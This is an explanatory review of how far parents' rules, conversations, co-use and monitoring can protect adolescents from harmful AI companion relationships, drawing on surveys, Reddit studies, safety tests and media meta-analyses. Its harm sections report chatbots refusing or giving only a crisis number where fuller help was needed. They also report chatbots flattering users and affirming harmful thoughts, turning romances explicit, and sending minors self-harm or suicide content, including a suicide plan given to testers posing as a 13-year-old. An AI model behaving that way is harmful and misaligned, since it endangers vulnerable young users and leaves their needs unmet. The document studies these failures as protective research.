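# How much parents can protect adolescents from harmful AI companion relationships

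## What parental mediation and AI companions are

Parental mediation is the research term for what parents do to manage a child's media use or reduce its effects. Parents set rules about screens, talk with the child about what appears on them, watch or play along, and check what the child is doing. Researchers developed the idea for television and later applied it to games, the internet and social media, and more recently to chatbots that run on generative AI, which is software that produces text, images or speech on request.

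An AI companion is a chatbot that people use for friendship, romance, role-play or emotional support. Adolescents mostly talk to companions in private and on their own devices, so parents are the adults best placed to step in. Clinicians and regulators worry that companions can make adolescents dependent, expose them to sexual or dangerous content, respond badly in a crisis, or reduce their contact with other people. How much of this harm parents can prevent depends partly on what they do, and "mediation" covers four quite different activities.

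### The four kinds of mediation

Restriction covers rules, time limits, blocks and the removal of apps. A parent who bans television after nine o'clock is using restriction. For *What Parents Can See*, Berkane, Bischops and colleagues (2026) collected 1,628 posts about young people and AI companions from parenting and teenager forums on Reddit. One parent in these posts blocked Character.AI, an app for chatting with fictional or custom characters, after finding their child on it. Another allowed a ten-year-old fifteen minutes a day on ChatGPT.

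Active mediation means talking with children about media, by explaining, questioning, criticising or sometimes endorsing it. A parent watching television might say that the actors are only pretending to fight, or that the toy in the advertisement is smaller than it looks. One of the Reddit parents found a daughter's sexual chats with an AI and told her that the thoughts were normal but that this way of using AI might not be right for her age.

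Researchers call it co-use when a parent and child use a medium together, or coviewing when the medium is television. The chatbot equivalent would be a parent and a fifteen-year-old asking a Character.AI character questions together, but hardly anyone seems to do this. Berkane and colleagues found co-use in four parenting posts, and the accounts they describe involve young children, one of them "nearly four".

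Monitoring means checking what the child does without taking part, whereas in co-use the parent joins in. A parent who looks round the door to see which channel is on is monitoring, as is one who reads chat logs or keeps the computer in a shared room. One parent who read the logs said, "I know she's deleting the chats." Berkane and colleagues sorted the posts they studied by whether the parent joined in.

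In Berkane and colleagues' account of parental mediation theory, the original kinds of mediation were restriction, active mediation and co-use. Monitoring was added later. A likely reason is that parents could see what was on a living-room television as they walked past, but they don't see a chat on a phone unless they look for it. Sonia Livingstone and Ellen Helsper applied the framework to the internet in 2008. In 2011, Lynn Schofield Clark expanded it to include children's own agency and the emotional work of family life with digital media, and proposed participatory learning as a further strategy. Zhang and colleagues applied it to generative AI in 2025. They studied the family as a group of users and identified four strategies: instructive (active mediation), restrictive, co-use, and supervision (monitoring).

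Berkane and colleagues call the 2025 work the only application of mediation theory to generative AI in families, so the framework is much older than the evidence for applying it to this technology. Their own first look at what parents do covers 139 posts from parenting forums. Of these, 39% described restriction, 37% monitoring, 32% active mediation and 3% co-use, and a post could fall under several categories. Parents tend to post on such forums after a discovery or a crisis, so the percentages mostly describe parents who had already found something, rather than parents in general. The children were of all ages, not only adolescents.

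### What counts as a companion

*I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025) describes AI companions as digital friends or characters that a user can talk to at any time, in conversations that feel personal and not purely task-focused. This includes dedicated apps such as Character.AI, Replika and Chai, as well as general assistants such as ChatGPT or Claude when young people use them to talk about their day, share feelings or role-play. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates media for families, used nearly the same definition in the survey behind *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025). It told teenage respondents that ChatGPT or Claude counted if they used it as a companion, but that homework helpers, image generators and voice assistants that just answer questions did not.

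Under this definition, a chatbot is a companion if someone uses it as one, whatever it was designed for. The same ChatGPT account can be a chemistry tutor in the afternoon and a companion at night. Adolescents are also far more likely to use a general assistant than a dedicated companion product. *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (Faverio and Sidoti, 2025), a Pew Research Center survey, found that 59% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used ChatGPT and 9% had used Character.AI.

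Blocking a dedicated companion app removes the companion and little else, apart from some entertainment and story-writing. Blocking a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT also removes homework help, which *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports 54% of teenagers have used chatbots for. Many parents want to allow help with schoolwork but not emotional support, and blocking the whole app can't do that. *What parents say about their teen's AI use* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) found that roughly six in ten parents were comfortable with a chatbot helping with schoolwork and 18% with it giving emotional support or advice.

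Parents are also less likely to recognize a dedicated companion app than a general assistant. In the Reddit posts, parents mentioned general assistants about as often as teenagers did (22% against 20%) but companion apps about half as often (24% against 49%). A parent may well not know what PolyBuzz is, but one who does can learn a good deal from seeing it on an adolescent's phone. The ChatGPT icon is familiar, but seeing it there reveals almost nothing about how the adolescent uses the app.

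Companies' rules for minors don't neatly follow the line between companion apps and general assistants either. Michael Robb noted in a presentation, also titled *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, that Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chat in November 2025. OpenAI still lets teenagers chat freely with ChatGPT, and in August 2026 it launched a teenage version that it said should not use romantic language or encourage emotional dependence. Testers at Common Sense Media's research arm concluded in the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) that it "still talks like a friend when teens treat it like a person". Parents who forbid companion apps but allow ChatGPT for homework may therefore still be giving their child access to a companion.

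### How many adolescents use them

Headlines tend to conflate how many adolescents have ever tried an AI companion, how many use one regularly, and how many turn to one for emotional support. Three national surveys in the United States provide data on these questions. The newest, Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), surveyed 1,204 people aged 9 to 17. The table gives its figures for ages 13 to 15 and then 16 to 17.

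| Survey | Asked in | Ever used | Regular use | Emotional use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media, ages 13–17 | April–May 2025 | 72% (companions) | 52% a few times a month or more (companions) | 12% for emotional or mental health support |
| Pew (McClain and colleagues; Faverio and Sidoti), ages 13–17 | Sept–Oct 2025 | 64% (any chatbot) | about 30% daily (any chatbot) | 12% for emotional support or advice |
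| Common Sense Media, AI census | March 2026 | 71% and 77% (any chatbot) | 28% and 30% daily (any AI) | 39% and 48% of AI users, to discuss feelings or personal problems |

The 72% figure is the best known of these numbers and probably the least reliable. The 2025 survey found that a larger share of teenagers had tried a companion than Pew found, some months later, had used any chatbot. Both results cannot be right about the same population, because companions, as defined above, are a subset of chatbots. Robb, who heads research at Common Sense Media, gave Education Week (2025) a likely explanation: some respondents may have confused companions with general chatbots, even though the questionnaire explained the difference.

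The 52% counted as "regular" users includes anyone who used a companion a few times a month. The California School Boards Association (CSBA), in *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*, reports that 13% used one daily and 21% a few times a week. That leaves about 18% who used one only a few times a month, which is weak evidence of a relationship.

The surveys' figures for emotional use differ widely, at 12% in two surveys and 39% to 48% in the third, the census. Part of the gap arises because the census percentages are shares of AI users. As shares of all adolescents, they are roughly 35% at ages 13 to 15 and 44% at 16 to 17. Differences in wording probably explain most of the rest. Pew asked about getting "emotional support or advice", while the census question covered "discussing your feelings or personal problems", which would include a single complaint about a teacher.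 Use may also have grown in the five months between the two surveys. The census figure is closer to the other two when only frequent use is counted, as 13% of its AI users, aged 9 to 17, discussed feelings or problems with an AI at least weekly. When asked where they would go first with such a problem, 56% of all the young people in the census chose a trusted adult, 32% a friend and 5% a chatbot.

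So about one in eight American adolescents would say they get emotional support from a chatbot, and perhaps four in ten have told one how they feel. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reported a much higher figure from a survey of 5,500 students by the JED Foundation, a mental health charity. Nearly two-thirds of them used AI both for schoolwork and either as a companion or when stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed. That figure combines several kinds of use, and the students are not a national sample because they came from 21 schools and districts enrolled with the charity, according to its *JED Releases Preliminary Research on How Teens Are Using Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

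Pew recruited the teenagers in its national survey through their parents, and SSRS's *The Common Sense Media Census* (2026) describes the same method. Adolescents whose parents tend to ignore such invitations are presumably under-represented, and some who took part may have withheld things they would not want a parent to read.

Use also starts before adolescence. Most popular chatbots set a minimum age of 13, but a separate survey in the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) found that nearly half of 9- to 12-year-olds had already used one. Many parents of 13-year-olds are therefore dealing with an existing habit.

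### How a parent's action could reduce harm

A parent can protect an adolescent from a harmful AI companion relationship only if five things happen in order. The parent must learn that the adolescent is using a companion, judge correctly whether the relationship is harmful, and act. The action must then change either the adolescent's exposure to the companion or the adolescent's response to it, and that change must reduce the harm.

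The chance of success is the product of the chances at each link, where each one assumes that the earlier links held:

P(protection) = P(learns) × P(judges correctly) × P(acts) × P(exposure or response changes) × P(harm falls)

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five links works 80% of the time. All five then work together only about 33% of the time (0.8^5), leaving about two in three adolescents unprotected. If parents learn of the use only half the time and the other links stay at 80%, the figure drops to about 20%. The overall probability can't exceed that of the weakest link, so improving a link that already works well achieves little while another is weak.

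Parents may not know that their teenager uses chatbots. In Pew's survey, 51% of parents said their teenager used them, while 64% of teenagers said they did. Restriction can work without this knowledge, since a rule that keeps phones out of bedrooms at night limits the use of a companion even if the parent has never heard of it. But such a rule judges a whole class of use in advance, so it applies equally to an adolescent who is writing stories and one who is in trouble.

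Parents can overestimate or underestimate the risks of AI companions. Kim and colleagues showed 284 pairs of parents and 11- to 15-year-olds two versions of a chatbot's conversation with a student whose classmates had ignored their ideas. In one version the chatbot said it cared and promised always to be there; in the other it gave similar advice and mentioned that AI has no feelings. The adolescents more often preferred the warm version, and parents were more likely than their children to choose the plain one. Adolescents who preferred the warm version reported poorer relationships with family and peers, and more stress and anxiety, than the rest. A parent's own preference is therefore a poor guide to what attracts an adolescent, perhaps especially one who is struggling. Berkane and colleagues cite research in which parents treated single events, such as a mention of suicide or a flirtatious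 message, as the sign of high risk, while experts in child development looked for patterns over time. A parent who waits for an alarming message can therefore miss dependence, which is a pattern rather than a single event.

Restricting access may not reduce an adolescent's use of AI. In the 2026 census, 44% of AI users aged 9 to 17 used it on a school computer or tablet, and ChatGPT works without an account, so an adolescent blocked on the family phone may simply continue the conversation elsewhere. Active mediation tries to change how the adolescent responds to a companion. It can succeed without reducing hours of use if the adolescent comes to take the companion's flattery less seriously.

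The last link depends on whether the companion was causing the harm. In the JED survey, students who used AI when in distress reported worse mental health. Kayla Anderson, who led the research, told NPR that the data could not show whether the AI use contributed or whether students already in distress were more likely to turn to it. If the distress came first, a parent can complete every earlier step and remove the companion without relieving the distress. Some of the teenagers in the Reddit posts described a chatbot as the only thing they could confide in, and removing it could make matters worse for them.

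## How companion relationships can harm adolescents

An AI companion can harm adolescents by making them dependent on it, drawing them into sexual or violent conversations, agreeing with harmful thoughts, responding badly in a crisis, or taking the place of other people. Parents can notice only some of these problems without reading the chats. Most studies rely on what adolescents report happened to them, and far fewer test whether the companion caused it.

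Radesky, Bragg and Hiniker (2026), in *Risks and Consequences of Children’s Use of Social AI*, list similar harms: data harvesting, overtrust, sexual interactions, attachment and manipulation, and dependence through compulsive use. Their article is an opinion piece in a medical journal, so they argue from what is known about child development and do not measure the harms. Any service that stores intimate conversations can misuse the data, but they also describe a danger specific to companions, that a trusted "AI girlfriend" could learn when a user is easiest to sell to.

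### How many adolescents report harm

In a 2026 study, Sameer Hinduja and Justin Patchin asked a nationally representative sample of 3,466 Americans aged 13 to 17 about 13 kinds of bad experience with chatbots, and 47.1% reported at least one. Chatbots had asked 32.3% for personal information that made them uncomfortable, and 23.1% had felt manipulated or pressured. Chatbots had sent messages promoting self-harm to 14.7% and messages promoting suicide to 13.0%. Thirteen-year-olds reported most of the experiences more often than older teenagers did. Neuroscience News' *Why Young Teens Are Vulnerable to Conversational AI* reprints the study's abstract.

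The 47.1% could be a share of chatbot users or of all the teenagers surveyed. Florida Atlantic University's announcement, *60% of U.S. Teens Have Tried AI Chatbots, 11.4% Use Them Daily*, describes it both ways. Only 60.2% of the sample had ever used a chatbot, so if the figure covers everyone surveyed, about 78% of users had a bad experience. If it covers only users, about 28% of all the teenagers surveyed had one. Gallagher (2026), in *Setting Boundaries for AI Companions*, reads it as a share of users, which seems more likely.

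The survey was anonymous, which probably helped adolescents admit things they would hide from a parent. But it recorded what chatbots did, not what happened to the adolescents afterwards. An adolescent who once received false information from a chatbot counts towards the 47.1% just as much as one who received messages promoting suicide. The share of adolescents who came to harm could be much smaller.

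### Attachment that grows into dependence

Adolescents who become dependent on AI companions often started using them for ordinary reasons. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2025) analysed 318 posts from Character.AI's Reddit forum by users who gave their age as 13 to 17. The reasons they mentioned most were coping with stress or distress (12.3% of posts) and loneliness (7.6%). Others wanted to write stories or were bored. Several had built a character to stand in for a parent.

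The researchers checked the posts for six signs of behavioural addiction and found all of them. The signs are that the activity dominates a person's thoughts, changes their mood, takes up more and more time, causes distress when it stops, conflicts with the rest of their life, and draws them back after they quit. Conflict was the most common, with 18.9% of posts expressing frustration at the writer's own use and 12.6% describing putting Character.AI ahead of everything else. One user reported 89 hours of screen time in a week. Fifteen posts (4.7%) described quitting and going back.

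The researchers found the posts by searching for words such as "addict", "obsess" and "unhealthy", so these percentages don't measure how common dependence is. The 4.7% is also not a relapse rate, because some of the writers may never have tried to quit, and those who quit for good had little reason to keep posting.

*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026), by members of the same research group, tries to explain what sustains the attachment. It studied 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model classified as probably written by teenagers. It points to three features of companions: they answer what the user has just written, keep details from earlier conversations, and present a recognisable character, so the user seems to share a past with someone. Knowing that the companion was artificial did not prevent guilt, obligation or grief, so a parent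 who explains that it is only a program may be telling an adolescent something they already know.

Warm wording alone can create some of this closeness. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 11- to 15-year-olds rated their emotional closeness to the warm chatbot at 3.62 out of 5 and to the plain one at 2.83. They rated the warm one higher for helpfulness too (4.29 against 3.88), but that difference was not statistically significant. A company could probably make a chatbot feel less like a friend without making it much less useful. However, the participants only read two short transcripts, and feeling close to a chatbot after 175 words is very different from depending on it.

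The evidence that distress leads to dependence on AI is stronger than the evidence that dependence leads to distress. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that followed Chinese adolescents over time. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health. The study dates from 2024 and covered AI in general, so it may miss harms specific to current AI companions.

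Some of the distress may start at home. According to *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence*, adolescents who had experienced more emotional abuse also depended more on AI. The researchers surveyed them only once, so they can't tell which came first. But if some adolescents turn to AI companions to escape their parents' mistreatment, those parents are the wrong people to rely on for protection.

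Dependence is the easiest of these problems to notice without reading the chats. The Character.AI users described losing sleep, skipping meals, getting lower grades and giving up hobbies. A parent could notice any of these changes, but depression or heavy gaming can look the same. Some adolescents also hide their use out of shame.

### Sexual and age-inappropriate exchanges

Some adolescents customise a character for sexual conversation. Others start an innocent romance that the chatbot turns explicit. In posts that Berkane and colleagues collected, one teenager complained that this happened to every sweet romance they started. Maheux and colleagues (2026), who recorded young people's use of generative AI directly rather than asking them to recall it, also found sexual, romantic and violent themes, especially among younger users.

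A companion adapts to whatever the user responds to, so an exchange can escalate as long as the user keeps replying. Radesky and colleagues compare this to grooming, in which an abuser wins a child's trust for sexual purposes. Children who are groomed online have high levels of shame, depression, anxiety and suicidal thinking, and Radesky and colleagues argue that a chatbot could have similar effects. They also worry that adolescents will learn a distorted idea of how partners behave.

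The comparison with human grooming is plausible, but they cite no study that measured these effects in chatbot users. Part of the harm from a human groomer presumably comes from demands for photographs or a meeting, and a chatbot can't meet anyone. Teenagers seldom complain. A quarter of their posts in Berkane and colleagues' collection discussed romantic or sexual use, but only 6% raised sexual or age-inappropriate content as a risk. They may be right, or they may be too inexperienced to recognise the harm.

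Sexual exchanges needn't leave any sign outside the chat. They are obvious, though, to a parent who reads the log.

### Agreement that reinforces harmful thoughts

Chatbots tend to agree with users and flatter them, which researchers call sycophancy. This is partly because developers train models to produce the kinds of replies people choose when comparing alternatives, and people often prefer praise to correction. An adolescent might write that all their friends secretly hate them, or that eating less would solve their problems. If the chatbot agrees, its reply becomes part of the text it uses to generate the next one, and the idea can become more fixed with every turn.

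Experiments suggest that AI and on-screen characters can change what people think and do. Nagata and colleagues describe research, not specific to adolescents, in which a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made people more sure of themselves in a personal conflict and less willing to accept responsibility. In another experiment they cite, adolescents took more risks when an on-screen character encouraged risk-taking and fewer when it discouraged it. Neither experiment involved a companion that participants had known for months, and a long relationship might well have a stronger influence.

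Companions sometimes agree with dangerous plans. Nagata and colleagues report a test in which a simulated depressed adolescent planned to withdraw from people and talk only to AI companions. Ninety percent of the tested companions and emotional-support chatbots supported the plan.

The most serious concern is psychosis, in which a person loses contact with reality. Clinicians have described cases in which a chatbot seemed to trigger delusions, strengthen existing ones, help elaborate them, or become their subject. This evidence comes mostly from case reports, and people at risk of psychosis may use chatbots more in the first place. In a survey of 1,003 young adults, those at higher risk had more than twice the odds of intensive use. Nagata and colleagues think that AI may shape or amplify psychotic experiences without directly causing them.

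Parents have little chance of noticing when an AI companion harms an adolescent by agreeing with them. This can happen without many hours of use, and each reply can look kind on its own. A parent would have to read weeks of conversation to see the pattern.

### Failure in a crisis

An adolescent may tell a companion about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or another emergency, and the chatbot can miss the danger or make it worse. If the adolescent confides in nobody else, no other person can notice the mistake.

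Chatbots now handle explicit statements about suicide better than hints. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (2026), a research review, reports that most chatbots gave crisis resources when testers imitated the way adolescents talk about suicide, and that newer models had improved at answering explicit statements. But when the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as a 13-year-old struggling with self-harm, it received harmful content 44% of the time, including a suicide plan. *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues, 2025) tested the most visited companions and general assistants on adolescent health crises. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026) describes the safeguards found in that study as inconsistent, and companion products as a particular concern.

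The testers wrote the messages, so these results show what chatbots produce, not how a distressed adolescent would react. Companies have also since replaced many of the models tested. Even without a long-term study, it is clear that a chatbot shouldn't give a 13-year-old a suicide plan.

Parents told a US Senate hearing that two teenagers had died by suicide after long exchanges with chatbots that encouraged their plans, according to OPB's *Teens are having disturbing interactions with chatbots* (2025). Families have sued over such deaths. Nagata and colleagues conclude that the research so far does not suggest that chatbots directly cause suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Individual cases are hard to judge because adolescents in crisis are more likely to confide in a chatbot.

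An overcautious reply can also fail an adolescent. Schleider and Morris (2026), in *Debate: Conversational AI and young people's mental health*, argue that refusing to talk, or giving only a crisis line number, may protect the developer without meeting the adolescent's immediate need. They want chatbots to guide users towards evidence-based support. Parents may intervene too late because there may be no sign outside the chat before the emergency.

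### Displacement of human contact

Time with a companion can replace time with friends and family. In ASU News' *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* (2026), Arizona State University researcher Thao Ha explains that adolescents learn to manage emotions, settle conflicts and set boundaries through emotionally charged contact with other people. A companion gives them little practice at this because it is always available and rarely objects. Adolescents who find it difficult to deal with people may retreat to the companion, which can make dealing with people even more difficult.

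Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. At the second survey, users who engaged more intensively spent less time with people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being. The first link had a standardised coefficient of −0.17 and the second about 0.14. Such a coefficient gives the change in one measure, in standard deviations, that goes with a rise of one standard deviation in the other. Multiplying the two gives the association that runs through human contact:

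−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

A user one standard deviation above average in intensity would therefore score about a fiftieth of a standard deviation lower on well-being by this route. That is a very small difference, although a few users could withdraw badly without changing the average much.

The study also can't establish that companions reduced human contact. Zhang and colleagues measured time spent with people in the second survey, along with the later measures of engagement and well-being, so they can't rule out that people who already had little company used companions more. Nearly two-thirds of the original users had dropped out by then, and the study covered Character.AI users in general, not adolescents specifically.

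Randomised trials can separate the effects of chatbot use from problems users already had, because the researchers decide who uses a chatbot. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), one group talked to a companion for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks while another played word games. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or effects on their relationships. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that the trial had 183 participants and that, four weeks after it ended, the word games were more habit-forming than the companion.

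*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which every participant used a chatbot. Participants became slightly less lonely, but they also spent less time with real people and became more emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Because the trial had no comparison group that went without a chatbot, the researchers could not rule out other explanations, such as holidays, for the changes in loneliness and socialising.

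The participants in both trials were adults who used a chatbot because researchers asked them to. The results are reassuring about a few weeks of ordinary use but are weak evidence about a lonely 14-year-old who chose an AI companion and has talked to it every night for a year.

A parent may notice that an AI companion is displacing other relationships when friends stop visiting or the teenager talks much less at home. But many teenagers become more private with their parents anyway, so a parent could easily mistake these changes for a normal part of growing up.

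### What adolescents gain

In Berkane and colleagues' collection of Reddit posts, 40% of those by teenagers mentioned a benefit and 31% a risk. Emotional support was the most common benefit (27%), followed by entertainment and creative writing (12%). Some teenagers said regular conversations with chatbots eased their depression or loneliness. One practised small talk and flirting in a dating simulator and felt less nervous in person. Another realised with a chatbot's help that what they had thought of as bullying was sexual assault.

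Surveys also find satisfied users. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, surveyed a nationally representative sample of Americans aged 12 to 21. AJMC's *AI Chatbot Use for Mental Health Advice Rises Sharply Among US Youth* (2026) reports that 19.2% had sought mental health advice from a chatbot and that 91.7% of those found it helpful. People may rate advice highly because it flatters them. These benefits are self-reported, but so are most of the harms, and anyone who discounts self-reports should discount both.

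The adolescents who gain most from a companion may also be those at most risk, since having nobody else to talk to is a good reason to value it and also to become dependent on it. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* describes a large study of Japanese adults in which companion use was most strongly associated with higher well-being among the loneliest. It also cites research linking intensive use, combined with weak human support, to lower well-being.

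A parent who takes the companion away ends the support along with the harm, and may cause some grief. In the Character.AI posts that Namvarpour and colleagues studied, 22 writers were upset or frustrated by updates, some of which had deleted characters they were attached to. Radesky and colleagues recommend addressing the need that the AI meets for the teenager. They suggest, for example, helping a teenager without friends find offline activities that match their interests, and offering counselling to one who uses AI for mental health support.

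### How far findings on older media apply

Whether findings on parental mediation of television, games and social media carry over to companions depends mainly on four conditions.

| Condition | Television | Games | Social media | AI companions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can a parent see the content? | Yes, from across the room | Mostly, but not players' private chat | Public posts, but not private messages | Only by reading the logs |
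| Is it the same for every user? | Yes | Largely | No, but many users see the same posts | No, the software writes each reply for one user |
| Does harm come from exposure or a relationship? | Mostly exposure | Exposure and time spent, sometimes other players | Both | Mostly a relationship, but exposure for sexual content |
| Is there a single gate? | Often one family set | Often one console or account | No, several apps | No, many apps, browsers and school devices |

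The first two conditions affect how well a parent can judge the risk. A film board can watch a film once and rate it for every family. Testers can try out a companion, but their conversations with it will differ from those of a particular 15-year-old, so even a well-informed parent can judge a companion less reliably than a film.

Halving the time an adolescent spends with an AI companion would not necessarily halve the harm, because harm also depends on the role the companion plays in their life. Twenty minutes a night with a companion that is an adolescent's only confidant may do more harm than three hours of fantasy role-play, but a time limit would mainly restrict the role-play.

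Blocking is harder because companions are available on many platforms. The posts that Berkane and colleagues collected named 14. But a user can't always replace one companion with another. Some of the Character.AI users tried similar sites, and one was unhappy at having to leave behind the character they cared about most. Blocking a single app could interrupt an attachment even when a dozen others are available.

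Older findings on restricting content should apply best to sexual material, and findings on bedtime rules should apply to late-night use, which reduces sleep whatever the conversation is about. The closest precedent for emotional reliance is probably private messaging with people an adolescent has met online, because parents can't see that relationship either. Findings about television violence are a poor guide to a chatbot that agrees with an adolescent who says nobody likes them.

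## What pooled studies of television, games and the internet found

Researchers have tested for decades whether children whose parents mediate their media use fare better than other children. A meta-analysis combines the results of many such studies into one average, here usually a correlation (r), which runs from −1 to 1. If rules and aggression have a negative correlation, children with more rules tend to be less aggressive. Most of the correlations in the main meta-analyses are close to zero. These meta-analyses all use studies gathered before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so none covers AI companions as adolescents now use them.

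### The pooled correlations

*Does Parental Mediation of Media Influence Child Outcomes?* (Collier, Coyne and colleagues, 2016) used 57 studies in separate meta-analyses of restriction, active mediation and coviewing. The outcomes were media use, aggression, substance use and sexual behaviour. Restriction had a pooled correlation of −.06 with these outcomes, so children with more rules did very slightly better. Active mediation did not correlate significantly with the four outcomes combined, but it did with aggression (−.08), sexual behaviour (−.06) and substance use (−.11).

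Coviewing had a correlation of +.09, which means that children who watched more with their parents tended to do slightly worse. A likely reason is that watching with a parent adds to a child's total viewing time, which wouldn't make the parent's company itself harmful.

In *Reducing Harm From Media*, Chen and Shi (2019) pooled 122 correlations from 52 studies with 74,159 participants. Restriction was better than active mediation at reducing the time children spent on media, while active mediation and co-use were better than restriction at reducing media-related risks. If the same holds for AI companions, a rule could help an adolescent who stays up talking to one until two in the morning, but conversation with a parent would do more for one who believes whatever the companion says.

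The closest outcome in this research to dependence on a companion is problematic internet use, the inability to stop online activities despite their bad consequences. Researchers measure it with questionnaires about loss of control, preoccupation and conflict with other people, which are similar to the signs of addiction in the Character.AI posts described earlier. Lukavská, Hrabec and colleagues (2022), in *The associations of adolescent problematic internet use with parenting*, pooled 40 reports with 91,312 participants and compared what parents do about media with how they behave in general.

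| What parents do | Results pooled | Participants | Pooled r | Range expected in 95% of populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth and support | 24 | 58,401 | −.17 | −.32 to −.02 |
| Discipline and supervision in general | 10 | 12,199 | −.10 | −.35 to .16 |
| Warmth combined with firm control | 8 | 5,431 | −.12 | −.37 to .14 |
| Active mediation | 11 | 30,545 | −.02 | −.17 to .13 |
| Restriction | 16 | 36,997 | .01 | −.41 to .42 |

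The pooled correlations for restriction and active mediation did not differ significantly from zero. Warmth had the strongest link with less problematic use, but that link was weak. *Parenting and Problematic Social Media Use*, a systematic review, similarly found more consistent evidence for affection and responsiveness than for anything parents do specifically about the internet. It also found more problematic use among adolescents whose parents often look at a phone while with them.

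Another meta-analysis, cited by Lukavská and colleagues, pooled 41 studies of problematic media use among people aged 5 to 22. Active mediation and co-use correlated significantly with problematic use, but restriction did not. Restriction was associated with less media use in studies of children and in mixed-age studies, but not in studies of adolescents.

### What a correlation of −.06 means

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes with variation in the other:

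(−.06)² = .0036, or 0.36%

If restriction has a correlation of −.06 with aggression, a linear relationship with the number of rules parents set accounts for less than 1% of the variation in aggression among children.

Another way to read the figure is to imagine 200 adolescents, half with stricter rules and half with looser ones, and to suppose that half of all 200 have some bad outcome. The share with the bad outcome in each group is then 50% plus or minus half the correlation:

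- stricter rules: 50% − 3% = 47%
- looser rules: 50% + 3% = 53%

If the rules caused the whole difference, they would protect six adolescents in every hundred. The same calculation gives about 44% versus 56% for active mediation and substance use, and about 41% versus 59% for parental warmth and problematic internet use.

This conversion works only when both splits are even, and serious harms usually affect far fewer than half of adolescents. It also requires yes-or-no measures of rules and outcomes, whereas most studies measure both on scales. If scores on both scales follow a bell curve and each is split at the midpoint, about 48% of adolescents with stricter rules would have the bad outcome, against 52% of those with looser rules. If the bad outcome is instead a score among the worst 5%, the figures are about 4.5% and 5.5%.

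One adolescent in a hundred is a small share of all adolescents, but nearly a fifth of the cases in the second group. Many parents would think a rule about phones at night worthwhile for that reduction in a severe outcome, provided the rule caused it.

### Why the reviews disagree

The reviews' findings differ partly because they average different outcomes. Active mediation seems to have little effect on how much time children spend on media, so a review that counts time as an outcome, as Collier and colleagues' does, will find a weaker overall effect than one that looks only at risks. The choice of outcomes probably also explains why co-use looks bad in one review and good in another. Children whose parents use media with them tend to spend more hours on it, but they also have a parent there who can comment on it.

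When a pooled average is close to zero, small decisions about which studies to include can determine whether a strategy appears to work. Collier's master's thesis on the same subject, *Does Parental Mediation of Media Influence Child Outcomes?* (2015), pooled 69 studies and included health outcomes. It reported averages of .07 for restriction, .01 for active mediation and .09 for coviewing, all as significant. The published article has a minus sign for restriction and no significant overall result for active mediation. Both versions conclude that parents can reduce some harm, so the change of sign may only reflect how the outcomes were coded.

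Researchers also disagree about what counts as each strategy. Lukavská and colleagues report that every study they pooled used its own questionnaire for active mediation and restriction, and that some counted monitoring as restriction. In *Parental mediation and the use of social networks*, Sevilla-Fernández, Díaz-López and colleagues (2025) reviewed 32 studies and found 27 names for mediation strategies. Only 20 of the studies defined mediation.

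The review sorted parents' strategies into restrictive ones and "enabling" ones, such as talking, using media together and some monitoring. Three studies measured "parental supervision". The review classed it as enabling in two studies from Spain, where more supervision was associated with less time on social networks, and as restrictive in one from Ecuador, where more supervision was associated with more time. Changing those labels would change the count of results for and against restriction.

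Even the standard categories of parental mediation may not be valid. *Are Confident Parents Really Aware of Children's Online Risks?* cites a review of ten parental mediation questionnaires that found no consistent evidence for two, three or any other number of distinct strategies.

Poor questionnaires also tend to make correlations look weaker than they are, because random error in the answers hides part of the pattern. The usual estimate is:

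observed r = true r × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that isn't random error. With reliabilities of .7 and .8, a true correlation of −.08 would be measured as about −.06. The real links may therefore be somewhat stronger than the published ones, but correcting for random error can't make a tiny correlation large.

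The studies may disagree partly because restriction helps in some families and backfires in others. In Sevilla-Fernández and colleagues' review, 16 studies compared restriction with time on social networks. Seven linked restriction to less time (one of them only among girls), four linked it to more, and five found no relationship. The results for enabling strategies and time were just as inconsistent, but all the studies that examined these strategies and bullying found fewer aggressors or victims.

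Two studies linked active mediation or open communication to less contact with strangers online, which is probably the risk in that review most like confiding in an AI companion. One study linked restriction to less contact with strangers, and another linked it to more. Sevilla-Fernández and colleagues suggest that a ban can make the forbidden thing more attractive. That is plausible, but parents probably also set more rules when they discover that their child is talking to strangers.

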